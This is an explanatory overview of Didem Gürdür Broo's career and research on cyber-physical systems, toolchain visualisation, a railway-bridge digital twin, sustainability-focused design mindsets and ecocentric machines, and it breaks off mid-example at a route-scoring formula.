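# Didem Gürdür Broo: career and research in cyber-physical systems

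## Education, posts and recognition

Didem Gürdür Broo is a computer scientist from Cyprus who works on cyber-physical systems, machines in which computers and physical processes continually act on one another. She holds a doctorate from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in mechatronics, which combines mechanics, electronics and software. She has since worked at the University of Cambridge and Stanford University, and now directs the Cyber-physical Systems Lab at Uppsala University in Sweden. Her best-known work is on robots inspired by nature. The ecosystems she studies include ant colonies, bird flocks and fungal networks, according to Uppsala University's *Meet Didem Gürdür Broo* (2025). She writes in her Uppsala University staff profile, *Didem Gürdür Broo*, that she wants future cyber-physical systems to be "interoperable and sustainable".

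Most of the public record of her career consists of profiles that she or her employers wrote, and some of the dates disagree.

### Cyber-physical systems and interoperability

The journalist Jack McGovan, writing in the EU's research magazine *Horizon*, defines a cyber-physical system as any system that involves a physical process in a feedback loop with a computer. *Visual Analytics for Cyber-physical Systems Development* (Gürdür and Törngren, 2018) more formally defines such systems as an integration of computational and physical processes. Cruise control in a car is a familiar example. A sensor measures the car's speed, and a computer compares it with the speed the driver chose and opens the throttle a little if the car is too slow. The car speeds up, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats. When a hill slows the car, the computer corrects the speed after the next reading.

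A spreadsheet that calculates the fuel cost of a car journey is pure software. It turns numbers into other numbers and doesn't affect how the car drives. A tracker that an insurer fits under the dashboard senses the physical world, but it only records speed and braking. Cruise control both measures the speed and changes it, so each action affects what the sensor reads next. Timing is therefore part of correctness, because the car keeps moving while the computer calculates, and a throttle command that would have been right two seconds ago may now be wrong.

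Self-driving cars, factory robots and smart cities contain many such loops at once, often with parts from different makers. To work together, these parts need interoperability, the ability of separate tools, machines or systems to exchange information and use it. Two robots with a working radio link may still fail to cooperate if one reports its position in a format that the other cannot interpret. The lab at Uppsala University mentions integrating diverse devices, platforms and protocols when it describes its research topics. Gürdür Broo's earlier research at KTH dealt with the same problem among the software tools that engineers use to design and test such machines.

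### Degrees

Her first degree was in computer engineering. A short biography from her doctoral years, Women Who Drone's *Didem Gurdur*, also lists graphic design, which may help explain her later interest in data visualisation. Her staff biography at Cambridge's Centre for Digital Built Britain says she graduated top of her class and won the prize for the best graduation project. Neither biography names the university or the year. In the University of Cambridge interview *Women in Engineering*, she said she had most enjoyed the classes on logic design, microprocessors and robotics, and had continued with these subjects in her master's degree.

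She took that degree at the Northern Cyprus campus of Middle East Technical University, in a programme called Sustainable Environment and Energy Systems, and submitted the thesis in July 2013. The programme's name might suggest wind farms or building insulation. Gürdür (2013), in *Architectural Energy-Delay Assessment of ABACUS Multiplier with Respect to Other Multipliers*, instead examined the energy use of a single component of a computer chip. (She published as Didem Gürdür until 2019 and as Didem Gürdür Broo from 2020.)

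A multiplier circuit writes out rows of partial products and then adds them up, as in multiplication on paper. The first step is trivial in binary, so designs differ mainly in how they add. Conventional array multipliers pass sums and carries down through rows of adders. ABACUS, then a recent proposal, compresses whole columns, which requires a circuit that detects how many ones a column contains. Gürdür built that circuit from parallel counters, which take in several bits and output the number of ones among them. She then compared the design with three established ones using PETAM, a power-estimation tool she had developed for the study and presented at a 2012 conference with her supervisor, Ali Muhtaroğlu. She judged them by energy-delay product, the energy an operation consumes multiplied by the time it takes, so low energy use alone would not make a slow design score well.

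ABACUS did worse than its original analysis predicted, especially for numbers shorter than 32 bits, because the column counting was hard to build efficiently from standard logic. At 64 bits it showed a potential improvement of nearly two times over two of the rival designs, the carry-save and ripple-carry arrays, and more at larger sizes. The thesis abstract gives no such result for the third, the Wallace tree. The comparison was also based on simulation, and it did little to address static power, which is lost to current leaking through transistors even when nothing is switching. The thesis is a narrow piece of circuit engineering, but in it she treated energy as a design criterion alongside speed, some years before sustainability became the stated theme of her research.

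At KTH she joined the mechatronics division. She first earned a licentiate, a Swedish research degree roughly halfway to a doctorate. Her thesis, *Making Interoperability Visible* (2016), was about the linked software tools that engineers use to develop cyber-physical systems. While working towards the doctorate, she coordinated a course in research methodology, taught project courses in advanced mechatronics and supervised students' theses. According to her Cambridge biography, she also worked on three EU-funded projects with universities and companies across Europe.

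The better date for Gürdür Broo's doctorate is 2019, although her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Didem Gürdür Broo*, gives 2018. KTH's notice of her defence, *Dissertation*, announced it for Friday 25 January, a date that fell on a Friday in 2019 but on a Thursday in 2018. Swedish doctoral candidates must pass the defence before receiving the degree. The discrepancy probably arose because Swedish universities publish a thesis some weeks before its defence, so hers could be dated 2018.

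### From Cambridge to Uppsala

She then became a research associate at Cambridge with the Laing O'Rourke Centre for Construction Engineering and Technology and the Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction, where she worked on data methods for roads, bridges and other infrastructure. Her Cambridge profiles don't include start or end dates, but she held the post between her defence in January 2019 and the fellowship that took her to Stanford. She was also one of the university's "data champions", who advise colleagues on managing research data. In the Cambridge interview, she said she next wanted a tenure-track position, her own research group working on human-centred and sustainable cyber-physical systems, and new courses for engineering students.

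The fellowship came from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's programme for researchers who move between countries and sectors. *Mind the Gap*, from the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction, announced it as an individual fellowship to develop a framework for designing future cyber-physical systems, in collaboration with Professor Leifer's designX research lab at Stanford. The project's short name is Sustainable-CPS.

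Accounts of the fellowship's dates and hosts do not fully match. *New systems for intelligent transport and smart cities*, the project description in the EU's database of funded research, CORDIS, sets out a 24-month plan. Gürdür Broo would spend about a year at Stanford developing the framework and then return to Sweden to test it in workshops. McGovan describes Sustainable-CPS as a four-year project. The fellowship may have taken longer because she paused it or started late, but neither account explains the difference, and the actual length is unclear. McGovan also dates the grant to 2021, while CORDIS lists it under a 2019 call for proposals, so 2021 may be the year the funding began rather than the year she won it.

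The fellowship plan was for KTH to hold the grant for the first twelve months and Uppsala for the second twelve, with Stanford as the partner organisation throughout. CORDIS now gives an Uppsala address for the coordinator, most likely because Uppsala held the grant last, though it may have held it from the start. Gürdür Broo's own biography mentions only Stanford in connection with the fellowship.

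At Uppsala she belongs to the Division of Computer Systems in the Department of Information Technology, where she founded the Cyber-physical Systems Lab. She had arrived by 26 May 2023, when she updated the English version of her staff page, Uppsala University's *Didem Gürdür Broo*. That page gives her title as "Associate senior lecturer/Assistant Professor", two English translations of *biträdande universitetslektor*, the title on her Swedish profile. The post is fixed-term, but its holder can apply for promotion to a permanent senior lectureship, so it is close to the tenure-track position she had hoped for.

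Her title has stayed the same in every dated source since. *Cyber-physical Systems Lab at Uppsala University*, the lab's entry on b2match, a partner-finding site for research projects, listed her as an assistant professor in January 2026. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, gave the same title in *Spotlight on Didem Gürdür Broo* (2026) on 13 May. Unless she has been promoted since then, she is still an assistant professor in late 2026. ELLIS also lists her as a member, and its profile names the founding of the lab as a highlight of her career.

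### Editing, teaching and public work

In April 2025, Uppsala University announced her most senior editorial post, editor in chief of Elsevier's *Journal of Industrial Information Integration* (*Didem Gürdür Broo appointed as new Editor in Chief*, 2025). The announcement lists the journal's impact factor as 10.4, meaning that its recent articles were cited about ten times each, on average, in the year of the count. Six of the nine journal articles that dblp listed for her in May 2024 had appeared there, the first in 2016.

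The appointment followed years of smaller editorial jobs. As a doctoral student she was a guest editor of *Designs*, an open-access engineering journal, and sat on the programme committees of two conference series. Her Uppsala profile lists associate or topic editorships at three journals, two special issues and reviewing for more than 17 journals. The page had the same figures in 2023, before she became editor-in-chief, so they may be out of date.

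On her profile, Gürdür Broo writes that she teaches "in a few courses/modules" at Oxford and Cambridge, without naming the courses or the years. The statement was already there in May 2023, so it is evidence of guest or part-time teaching at both universities but does not establish that she still teaches there. She also mentions that she mentors young women and trans people who want to go into fields such as data science and the ethics of AI.

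Gürdür Broo also writes and speaks for general audiences. *Tech firms are winning the AI race because they understand data*, which she wrote while at Cambridge for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argues that traditional companies need to gather better data or fall behind. In 2025 she discussed multi-robot systems in UppTalk, Uppsala's popular-science seminar for alumni and the public. In 2026 she judged the Honda Mobilityland Youth Innovation Awards, an international innovation competition for students, which took her to the Suzuka circuit during the Formula 1 Japanese Grand Prix. Her own lab, CPS-Lab, reported both events.

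### Honours

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship is the most significant of her individual awards, because applicants compete for it with a research proposal and it funds the research. The programme later named her its "Fellow of the Week", according to her Uppsala profile, which doesn't give the date.

She is also a Senior Member of IEEE, the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, and held that grade by the time her Cambridge centre announced her fellowship. Engineers apply for the grade, and IEEE awards it based on their professional record. The centre said she received it for "significant performance and excellence over the last five years", which closely follows IEEE's own criteria.

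Three further honours are places on published lists, and the evidence for them varies. The best documented is the 2023 list "50 women in robotics you need to know about". The organisation Women in Robotics (2023) produced it, and Robohub published it on 4 October that year as *50 women in robotics you need to know about 2023* (2023). McGovan reports Gürdür Broo's selection and connects it with her work on collaborative robots, autonomous vehicles and smart cities. The organisers aim to show the range of roles that women have in the industry and include people of all ages and career stages, so a place on the list reflects visibility more than scientific rank.

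Her own profile is the main evidence for the other two. She writes that she has been on the "100 Women in AI Ethics" list. The organisation Women in AI Ethics has published its list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" since 2018 to recognise overlooked voices in the field. A committee chooses the names once a year, and its members are not eligible. Gürdür Broo is not on the 2022 list, but her staff page already mentioned the honour in May 2023, so she was probably in a different edition published before then.

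She also reports being named one of the "Global Top 100 Innovators in Data & Analytics". The name matches a yearly list from Corinium, a company that runs events for data executives. Corinium said in its announcement of the 2020 list, *2020 Global Top 100 Innovators in Data & Analytics* (2020), that it wanted to highlight people in its own network of business leaders. The announcement does not give the selection criteria or name the hundred people, so the year of her listing and the reasons for it remain unconfirmed.

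## Data visualisation and digital twins at KTH and Cambridge

Gürdür Broo's research at KTH started from a practical problem in engineering companies. A team that designs a cyber-physical system uses a different program for almost every kind of work, such as storing requirements, holding mechanical drawings, simulating control software, compiling code and running tests. Data have to pass between these programs, which together form a toolchain, but much of the knowledge about which tools exchange data exists only in experts' heads.

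*Visual Analytics Towards Tool Interoperability*, a 2016 position paper by Gürdür, Asplund and colleagues, links poor interoperability between tools to high development costs and lower product quality. Suppose a company is building a warehouse robot, and an engineer updates the requirements database because the customer now wants the robot to lift 40 kilograms instead of 30. If the simulation program reads that database every night, the control engineers have the right load the next morning. If they copied the old figure into a spreadsheet months ago, they will keep tuning the motors for 30 kilograms and may not notice until a prototype fails.

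### Drawing a toolchain

For her licentiate thesis, *Making Interoperability Visible*, Gürdür Broo first reviewed how other researchers assessed interoperability. Most used something like a maturity model, which places an organisation on one of several levels. She found that these models covered only some aspects of interoperability and gave no guidance on improving it.

Another option was to describe the toolchain in a formal model and generate the connections between tools from it. Gürdür and colleagues thought this suited new toolchains better than existing ones. Companies have already spent heavily on tools and training, and a simplified model can leave out how the tools work together in practice. The researchers therefore proposed starting from a company's existing toolchain and making it visible.

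The first step is to record the facts that the position paper lists for tools and their links: which tools interact, how often, what data they share, how many people use them and where those people are. At the robot company, one entry might be that the simulation program has twelve users in Gothenburg and reads load limits from the requirements database once a night. Some of this information is in databases and log files, and experts have to supply the rest.

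An analyst then filters the records and draws them. Companies usually draw toolchains as block diagrams, boxes joined by arrows, which leave out the number of users, the frequency of exchanges and the location of databases. The thesis tried three richer kinds of drawing in a case study:

- A node-link diagram shows each tool as a circle and each exchange as a line. A heavily used tool gets a large circle and a rarely used one a small circle.
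- A circular ideogram places the tools around the edge of a ring and draws the exchanges as bands across the middle. Geneticists use the same form to compare chromosomes.
- A balloon layout is a node-link diagram with an extra step. A clustering algorithm first finds groups of closely connected tools, and the drawing keeps each group together.

The clustering matters because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of tools. Five tools can form 10 pairs, but 40 tools can form 780 (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and a plain node-link diagram with even a fifth of those links is hard to read. Grouping the tools makes the diagram readable but removes some detail. Gürdür and colleagues warned that too coarse a picture can hide the pattern an engineer needs, so they wanted users to be able to move between several levels of detail.

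In the last step, the toolchain architect, who chooses and connects the tools, explores the drawing. The architect can look for circles without lines, which represent tools that exchange no data with others. At the robot company, the control engineers' spreadsheet would be one of them. The architect can also see which tools many others depend on and would therefore be hard to replace. Gürdür and colleagues imagined an interactive dashboard with separate views for different users. Such interaction distinguishes visual analytics from visualisation, because the user filters the data, runs an automatic analysis, looks again and asks a new question.

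Gürdür Broo also worked on the approach with industry. Her 2016 journal article on visualising toolchains shares the thesis's main title, *Making Interoperability Visible*. She wrote it with Jad El-khoury, a colleague in KTH's Department of Machine Design, and with Tiberiu Seceleanu and Luka Lednicki, who worked at the Västerås corporate research centre of ABB, a large maker of electrical equipment and industrial robots.

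A line on such a drawing shows that two tools exchange data, but not that the engineers who receive the data interpret them correctly. The simulation program may receive the 40-kilogram figure every night while its users wrongly assume that the figure includes the weight of the robot's gripper. To find that error, someone has to check what the data mean to the people who send them and to those who receive them.

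In 2016, Gürdür Broo and colleagues acknowledged that suitable measures of toolchain interoperability were not yet available. She published a paper on measuring it that year, but the problem remained after she left KTH. Alvarez-Rodríguez, Mendieta and colleagues (2023) still titled their case study of digital hardware design *Towards a method to quantitatively measure toolchain interoperability in the engineering lifecycle*.

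The licentiate thesis concludes that visualisation is necessary for understanding toolchains, but its case study tested only whether the approach was applicable. Showing that architects need visualisations would require giving them to one group of architects and a plain table of links to another, then comparing how many faults each group found. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that a company can't repair links it doesn't know about.

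### Data analytics as a middle stage

Her doctoral thesis extended the approach from toolchains to cyber-physical systems in general. In several case studies, she built and tested visual tools to help people make decisions about the challenges of interoperability, complexity and sustainability.

In their 2018 paper on visual analytics, Gürdür and Törngren distinguish three kinds of complexity. Structural complexity concerns how a system's parts can combine, while dynamic complexity concerns how the system behaves in use and changes over time. Socio-political complexity comes from the people and groups involved. Martin Törngren, a professor at KTH, had studied the integration of engineering tools and the limits of the engineers who use them. People have limited memory, they reason with biases, and specialists from different fields misunderstand one another. A shared picture of the data can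 help with all of these problems.

Gürdür and Törngren use the example of a fleet of self-driving taxis, in which engineers, city planners, business experts, policymakers and passengers all have a stake but different concerns. A dashboard would let these groups examine the same data, and Gürdür and Törngren expected the discussions during its design to be useful in themselves. They devised the case to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence that the method works. The example also combined systems thinking with design thinking, a combination that later became part of Gürdür Broo's three mindsets for designing sustainable systems.

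The case studies repeatedly had problems with data. According to KTH's summary of the thesis, analytics depends on the availability, accessibility, quality, volume and variety of data. A factory that never recorded the temperature of its motors has an availability problem. If the readings exist but only the maintenance contractor can open them, the problem is accessibility. If half the sensors have drifted by five degrees, the problem is quality. A large volume of data doesn't make up for any of these, and Gürdür Broo stressed that much of what manufacturers store is of little use for analysis.

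Gürdür Broo's main general claim is that data and visual analytics form a stage between digitalisation and machine intelligence, meaning systems that learn from data or use them to make decisions. A repair shop that moves its paper logbooks into a database has digitalised them. If it then plots breakdowns by machine and month and finds that one pump fails every winter, it is using analytics. A program that learns to predict the next failure is an example of machine intelligence. She argued that only a fraction of companies had machine intelligence throughout the business, and that one important reason was that the others had not built up their analytics.

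The argument is convincing for cases like the pump. People who plot the breakdowns will discover that the dates are wrong or that two workshops use different names for the same fault, and a program trained on those records would have learned the errors. The argument is less convincing as a rule for every use of AI, because companies can now buy language models that summarise reports or draft code without first analysing their own records. Using such a model to find out how often a particular pump has failed still requires a record of the failures.

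She advised companies to decide what data would be useful before collecting more, hire data scientists and analysts, and give them access to the data. She also recommended that companies write down their plans for managing data, share those plans with employees, and check the quality of the data they store.

Part of the evidence came from a survey of Swedish industry by Gürdür, El-khoury and Törngren (2019), *Digitalizing Swedish industry*. More than a hundred people completed a questionnaire on how ready their industry was for data analytics. Percentages from a sample of that size are rough, since the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way when a hundred randomly chosen people split evenly on a question. Answering was also voluntary, and people already interested in data are more likely to respond, which would make industry look readier than it is. A survey like this can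 identify the kinds of difficulty companies face, but it is a poor guide to how common each one is. A single survey also cannot show that analytics has to come before machine intelligence, because researchers would need to follow the same companies for years to establish that.

Gürdür Broo presented the argument to a wider audience in her January 2020 article for The Conversation, writing that many companies lagged in AI because their data were missing, inaccessible or of poor quality. These are plainer terms for three of the five properties in the thesis.

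A recent poll partly supports her diagnosis. The Swedish trade publication IT-Branschen reported in 2026, six years after her article, that 81% of Nordic respondents from industry were still exploring AI or running pilots, and that 50% named data quality or availability as one of the biggest obstacles to using AI more widely. The figures need some caution because IFS, which sells business software, ran the poll at its own event. The audience was probably more interested in AI than industry as a whole, and IFS has a commercial reason to point to data problems that software could solve.

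### A railway bridge and its digital twin

At Cambridge, Gürdür Broo moved from the data that engineers produce at their desks to data from structures already in use. A digital twin is a digital model of a physical asset, updated with data from that asset. A designer's computer model of a bridge is not yet a twin, because it doesn't change when the real bridge cracks or carries a heavier train. One example of a digital twin is that of a railway bridge in Staffordshire, England.

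Cambridge researchers worked with Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway infrastructure, on two new bridges over the West Coast Main Line. The builders put fibre-optic sensors in the main girders, the concrete deck, the sleepers and other parts. One bridge, a steel structure about 27 metres long, has strain sensors at 108 places. According to the Centre for Digital Built Britain (CDBB), the researchers later connected the bridges to a permanent power supply so that the sensors could run day and night.

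Each of these sensors is a short section of optical fibre with a regular pattern in its core that reflects one wavelength of light. When a train crosses, the girder stretches slightly and the fibre stretches with it, which widens the pattern and lengthens the reflected wavelength. A computer converts the change into strain, the amount of stretch as a fraction of the original length. Warm weather also lengthens the wavelength, so the engineers have to separate the effect of heat from that of the train.

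The team then worked out the train's weight using bridge weigh-in-motion, a technique that uses the bridge as a scale. CDBB lists tilt sensors, deformation sensors and detectors that locate each axle. The team added humidity and temperature sensors, because both conditions affect accuracy, and cameras to identify the type of train.

The usual calculation starts from a calibration. Suppose an axle of 10 tonnes at a certain point bends the deck by 0.2 millimetres. A single axle that bends it by 0.4 millimetres at the same point must weigh about 20 tonnes. Several axles of a real train are on the bridge at once, so their effects add up:

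d = w₁I(x₁) + w₂I(x₂) + w₃I(x₃) + …

Here d is the measured bending at one moment, w₁ is the unknown weight of the first axle, x₁ is its position, and I(x₁) is the bending that one tonne at that position would cause. Finding several weights requires more than one equation, so the computer uses many readings taken while the train crosses, each with the axles in new positions, and chooses the weights that best fit all of them.

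A mobile connection carries the sensor data to the twin's database. The twin is built around a physics-based model of the bridge. Huseynov and Fidler's outline of the system in *Railway Bridge Monitoring* shows that the twin also receives axle weights from the weigh-in-motion system. With the loads known, a physical model can estimate the forces in parts of the bridge that have no sensor. A web dashboard shows bridge managers live and past readings.

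These managers might send an inspector if the same type of train begins to bend the deck more than it did a year earlier, or allow heavier trains if the bridge has strength to spare. They decide how to respond to the measurements and may take months to do so, whereas cruise control corrects a car's speed by itself. The alternative is visual inspection, which Huseynov and Fidler describe as subjective, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

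The system recorded 18,000 trains over more than ten months. The largest load, a freight train 750 metres long, used less than 15% of the bridge's structural capacity. CDBB says that, even allowing for anomalies, the new bridges have more than four times the capacity that current trains need. It concludes that future bridges could have half the structural support and still be safe, which would save a great deal of material and carbon.

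That conclusion extrapolates a long way from two bridges. Designers also have to allow for decades of metal fatigue, accidents and trains heavier than any now running, and engineers can learn little about those from ten months of normal traffic. Network Rail has about 28,000 bridges, from stone slabs to long estuary crossings. The measured train weights are useful for other bridges on the same line, because the same trains cross them. The spare capacity applies only to the two new bridges, and engineers would have to assess an old brick arch separately.

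Gürdür Broo's paper from the project, *Design and implementation of a smart infrastructure digital twin* (2022), dealt with how to build such a system. She wrote it with Miguel Bravo-Haro, who also co-authored two of the project's papers on weighing trains, and Jennifer Schooling, then director of the Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction. According to CDBB, its lesson is that a digital twin project should include systems, information and organisational perspectives. For a bridge, the systems perspective means treating it as part of a railway, with trains and neighbouring structures. The information perspective concerns which data a decision requires and in what form. The organisational perspective covers who reads the dashboard and has the authority to act on it, and a team can fail on this even when every sensor works.

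### What infrastructure executives thought

Gürdür Broo and Schooling studied the organisational side of digital twins by interviewing executives from the UK infrastructure industry. They used semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. *Digital twins in infrastructure*, published in the *International Journal of Construction Management*, reports the results.

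The executives agreed that they expected digital twins to reduce costs, improve maintenance and get more value from an asset over its whole life. They also agreed that a twin could succeed only as part of a wider digital transformation of the company. The main obstacles they named were culture, the adoption of technology and a shortage of skilled staff.

*Digital twins*, a summary by Gurdur Broo and Schooling for the construction press, reports that organisations within the same sector defined digital twins differently. Their definitions did not always match the research literature, where a twin typically simulates or mirrors the life of a physical thing. The journal article nevertheless describes the executives as very well aware of the definitions. Both statements can be true if each executive had a clear definition but not the same one. In that case, their agreement on benefits means less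 than it seems to, since one may have been praising a live model like the Staffordshire twin and another a detailed set of digital drawings.

The interviewees were senior people involved in digital transformation, who had good reason to believe in it. Maintenance crews or finance directors might have been harder to convince. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what project leaders found difficult than of whether digital twins save more money than they cost. Gürdür Broo and Schooling described real applications as still in their infancy.

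They also explained why digital twins are harder to build for infrastructure than for cars or aircraft. Infrastructure assets are meant to last 50 to 100 years, and some remain in use longer. Large projects rarely repeat, so teams have trouble applying what they learned on the last one, and the industry has no standard procedure for capturing data. Nobody knows exactly what condition most existing structures were in when new. The Staffordshire bridges avoid this last problem because their sensors were installed during construction, so later readings can be compared with the original ones. Sensors fitted to a Victorian bridge today can detect only changes that happen after they are installed.

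Gürdür Broo and Schooling recommended three strategies: digital transformation, cultural change and closing the skills gap. They wanted companies to explain the benefits of digital twins to staff and give existing employees an equal chance to learn digital skills. Gürdür Broo had similarly told companies in her doctoral thesis that collecting data was not enough without people who could use it.

Later work suggests that the disagreement over definitions extended beyond the people they interviewed. In *What is a Digital Twin Anyway?*, Abdelrahman, Macatulad and colleagues (2024) derived a definition for the built environment from more than 15,000 scientific publications. *Digital Twins for Bridge Management*, by a working group of bridge maintenance specialists, reports an international survey in which bridge owners differed on what a bridge twin requires and whether it is feasible. The owners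 saw promise in the idea but wanted clearer guidance on minimum requirements and practical benefits. Better training would help them use a twin, but they would still need guidance on how many sensors a bridge needs and when the cost is worth it.

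## Designing machines for sustainability and for nature

As a student, Gürdür Broo noticed that researchers in her field focused almost entirely on making machines more productive. She told McGovan that this was "a very narrow view of what we could get out of machines". Her work on toolchains and bridges gave engineers better information about systems they already had. In her EU fellowship project, Sustainable-CPS, she turned to what engineers should aim for when they design new ones.

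Gürdür Broo's project started from a criticism of her own profession. According to CORDIS, engineering education and practice focus on technical problems and by default leave out sustainability and social effects. A team building a delivery robot will set targets for speed, range and cost and test each prototype against them. If nobody sets a target for recycling the battery or considers the couriers who lose work, the robot can pass every test and still do harm. EU law already restricts hazardous substances in electronics and makes producers pay for recycling, but these rules only set minimum standards. Gürdür Broo wanted engineers to think about such effects while they could still choose between designs.

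### The year at Stanford

She spent the first project year, from September 2021 to August 2022, in Larry Leifer's designX group at Stanford, which studies how engineering teams design. She also worked with Sheri Sheppard, whose Designing Education Lab studies how people learn engineering. She planned to review research on future cyber-physical systems, find out how their properties affect sustainability, and then build a framework and tools for designers.

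The proposal listed connectivity, autonomy, intelligence and collaboration among the properties that strain traditional engineering. By the end of the first year, Gürdür Broo had identified the first three as the important ones, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. Each could matter for sustainability. If a robot chooses its own route, there is no driver to notice that the route blocks a school entrance. Learning from data requires computing power, which uses electricity. Connected robots can share a map, so one wrong entry may send the whole fleet down the same narrow pavement.

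### Three mindsets

The framework combines systems thinking, design thinking and futures thinking. Gürdür Broo combined the first two in her 2018 paper with Törngren and added futures thinking in *Transdisciplinarity and three mindsets for sustainability in the age of cyber-physical systems* (2022). CORDIS lists the 2022 paper among the publications for *Designing Human-centered Sustainable Cyber-physical Systems of the Future*. Transdisciplinary research crosses academic fields and usually involves people outside universities.

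Suppose a company wants to run 200 small delivery robots on the pavements of a medium-sized city. An ordinary engineering brief might ask for a robot that delivers a parcel within 30 minutes at the lowest cost. Each mindset would lead the designers to question that brief differently.

In systems thinking, a designer studies how things affect one another through connections and feedback. Gürdür Broo told McGovan that designers need to look at "all the systems adjacent" to the one they are building. For the robots, that means asking what else the fleet affects, what changes will follow, and whether they will cancel out the benefits. Say each robot delivery uses 30% less energy than a delivery by van, but the service is so cheap that people order 50% more often. Total energy use then rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Economists call this a rebound effect, and a company that measures only the energy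 per parcel will miss it. Gürdür and Törngren had warned in 2018 that interventions in cyber-physical systems can have unpredictable and unintended consequences.

In design thinking, designers start with the people who will live with a product and test rough versions with them. Here they would mainly ask whom the fleet affects, what those people need and what a cheap trial could reveal. A researcher could push a box on a trolley along the pavement at robot speed and might find that a wheelchair user can't get past it, or that an older customer can't bend down to lift out the parcel. Interviews might show that few customers need a parcel within 30 minutes and that most only want it delivered while they are at home. The company could then run slower trips with several parcels on each, which would also save energy.

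Futures thinking means considering several possible futures instead of a single forecast. Designers ask what the city could be like in 20 years, which of those futures people would want, and which decisions today would help bring it about. The city might close its centre to cars, leaving room for robots on the road. The company might also go bankrupt and leave behind 200 locked machines that nobody else can operate. That risk is a reason to choose replaceable batteries and published data formats now, so another operator could take over the fleet. In this case, interoperability, the subject of Gürdür Broo's research at KTH, would keep usable machines from being scrapped.

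Gürdür Broo told McGovan that without several perspectives "you can get tunnel vision" and forget how topics relate to one another. But asking more questions does not settle conflicts between the answers. Even after seeing the energy figures, customers may still want their parcels within 30 minutes, and the designers then have to decide whose interests count and how much.

### Testing the framework

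The later project report on CORDIS mentions one workshop to evaluate the framework but gives no participants or results.

*Integrating Systems, Design, and Futuristic Thinking for Sustainable Complex Systems Design* (Rouchitsas, Johansson and Gürdür Broo, 2025) describes a workshop that the three researchers held with eight PhD students. This may have been the same event. In a hands-on session, the participants used the combined approach to consider the social, environmental and ethical effects of technology, imagine alternative futures and question assumptions that engineers usually take for granted. In her summary for the lab's website, Gürdür Broo writes that the results show new possibilities for systems that are socially just and "genuinely sustainable".

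The workshop is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. A session with eight students can show that people understand a method and find it useful, but not that the machines they later design will use less energy or treat anyone more fairly. PhD students also have more time and freedom than engineers with a product deadline, and the researchers who ran the session had developed the approach. A stronger test would give the same brief to 20 design teams, teach the three mindsets to half of them, and ask outside judges to score the designs without knowing which teams had used the framework. Even that would measure only designs on paper, and the rebound effect in the delivery example would appear only once the robots were on the streets.

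According to CPS-Lab, the paper nevertheless won prizes for best paper and best presentation at an international conference on information and education technology in Fukuyama, Japan. Karin Johansson, a PhD student in the lab, presented it. The awards show that specialists in educational technology thought highly of the paper, and its evidence supports a claim about teaching better than one about sustainable machines.

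### Engineering education and lessons from aviation

Two other 2022 papers dealt with the people who design and supervise these systems. Gürdür Broo wrote *Rethinking engineering education at the age of industry 5.0* with Okyay Kaynak and Sadiq M. Sait. Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's name for industry that pursues workers' wellbeing, sustainability and resilience as well as efficiency. The paper's subject follows from the fellowship's starting point, because engineers who never study social and environmental effects are unlikely to consider them at work.

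The other paper, *Human-in-Loop Decision-Making and Autonomy* (Makri, Gürdür Broo and Neely, 2022), is about safety. The researchers looked to aviation for lessons because modern aircraft are among the most automated systems available. They distinguished automated systems, which do exactly what their programmers specified, from autonomous systems, which can change their actions to suit the situation. They expected most cyber-physical systems to remain between the two for the near future, needing support from a human in the loop to behave correctly in every situation.

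Makri and colleagues analysed 26 reports on aircraft accidents from 2016 to 2022, looking for the causes and the people or organisations involved. An accident rarely had a single cause. The most common contributing factor was failure to follow standard operating procedures, even though the industry had spent decades improving them. The researchers therefore recommended that designers of autonomous systems also plan for clear reporting of problems and for several layers of checks by different organisations, so that one mistake does not set off another.

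One weakness is that accident reports cover only flights that went wrong. If crews deviate from procedures just as often on flights that land safely, the deviations could appear in many reports without causing many accidents. Researchers would need records of ordinary flights to check this. The recommendation for layered checks is better supported, because it depends mainly on the finding that accidents tend to have several causes.

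Makri and colleagues also discuss who should be held accountable for a failure. One of their examples is a US Air Force plane that crashed near Dubrovnik in 1996, killing everyone on board. The official report blamed failures of command, crew errors and a badly designed approach procedure. Earlier researchers had concluded that the crew faced conflicting rules and may have acted as reasonably as anyone could. A similar dispute could arise if a delivery robot knocks someone over, because the remote supervisor, the fleet company and the map supplier may each have contributed, and each can blame the others. Working out who is accountable for what before the robots go into service would help, and it might also reveal a danger that nobody is checking.

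### The case for ecocentric machines

The project had so far focused on people. Its full title was "Designing Human-centered Sustainable Cyber-physical Systems of the Future", and Gürdür Broo edited a special issue of the journal *Technologies* on human-centred cyber-physical systems. In 2024, she published two papers in favour of ecocentric machines, meaning machines designed on the principle that ecosystems and other living things are valuable in themselves. CORDIS lists both papers among the project's results.

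Her co-authors were Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida who has written about rights for nature and for robots, and Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian researcher on the ethics of technology. In May 2024 the three contributed *Cultivating Ecocentric Machines* (2024) to a conference in St. Louis. In its subtitle, they call for a change of direction in the "anthropocentric lineage" of intelligent machines, the long line of machines built around human interests. They made the case in a journal that September, in *Re-imagining intelligent machines in an anthropocentric-ecocentric continuum* (Gürdür Broo, Gellers and Sætra, 2024). On a continuum, a machine can be more or less ecocentric, and a designer can make it more so without making it fully ecocentric.

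Sætra's earlier work on robot rights helps to explain what might lie along such a continuum. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, separates positions that people often confuse:

- Under ethical anthropocentrism, humans matter morally and other things matter little or not at all.
- Under axiological anthropocentrism, anything can have value, but only because humans find value in it.
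- Under axiological non-anthropocentrism, things can also be good or bad for other beings, whatever humans think of them.
- Under ethical biocentrism, living things have value simply because of what they are. Sætra gives midges and ticks as a test, since few people would miss them.

The delivery robots show what these positions could mean in a machine. Suppose the route through a park takes 10 minutes and disturbs two hedgehogs on an average night, while the route by road takes 14 minutes and disturbs none. The route planner picks the route with the lower score:

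score = minutes + λ × hedgehogs disturbed

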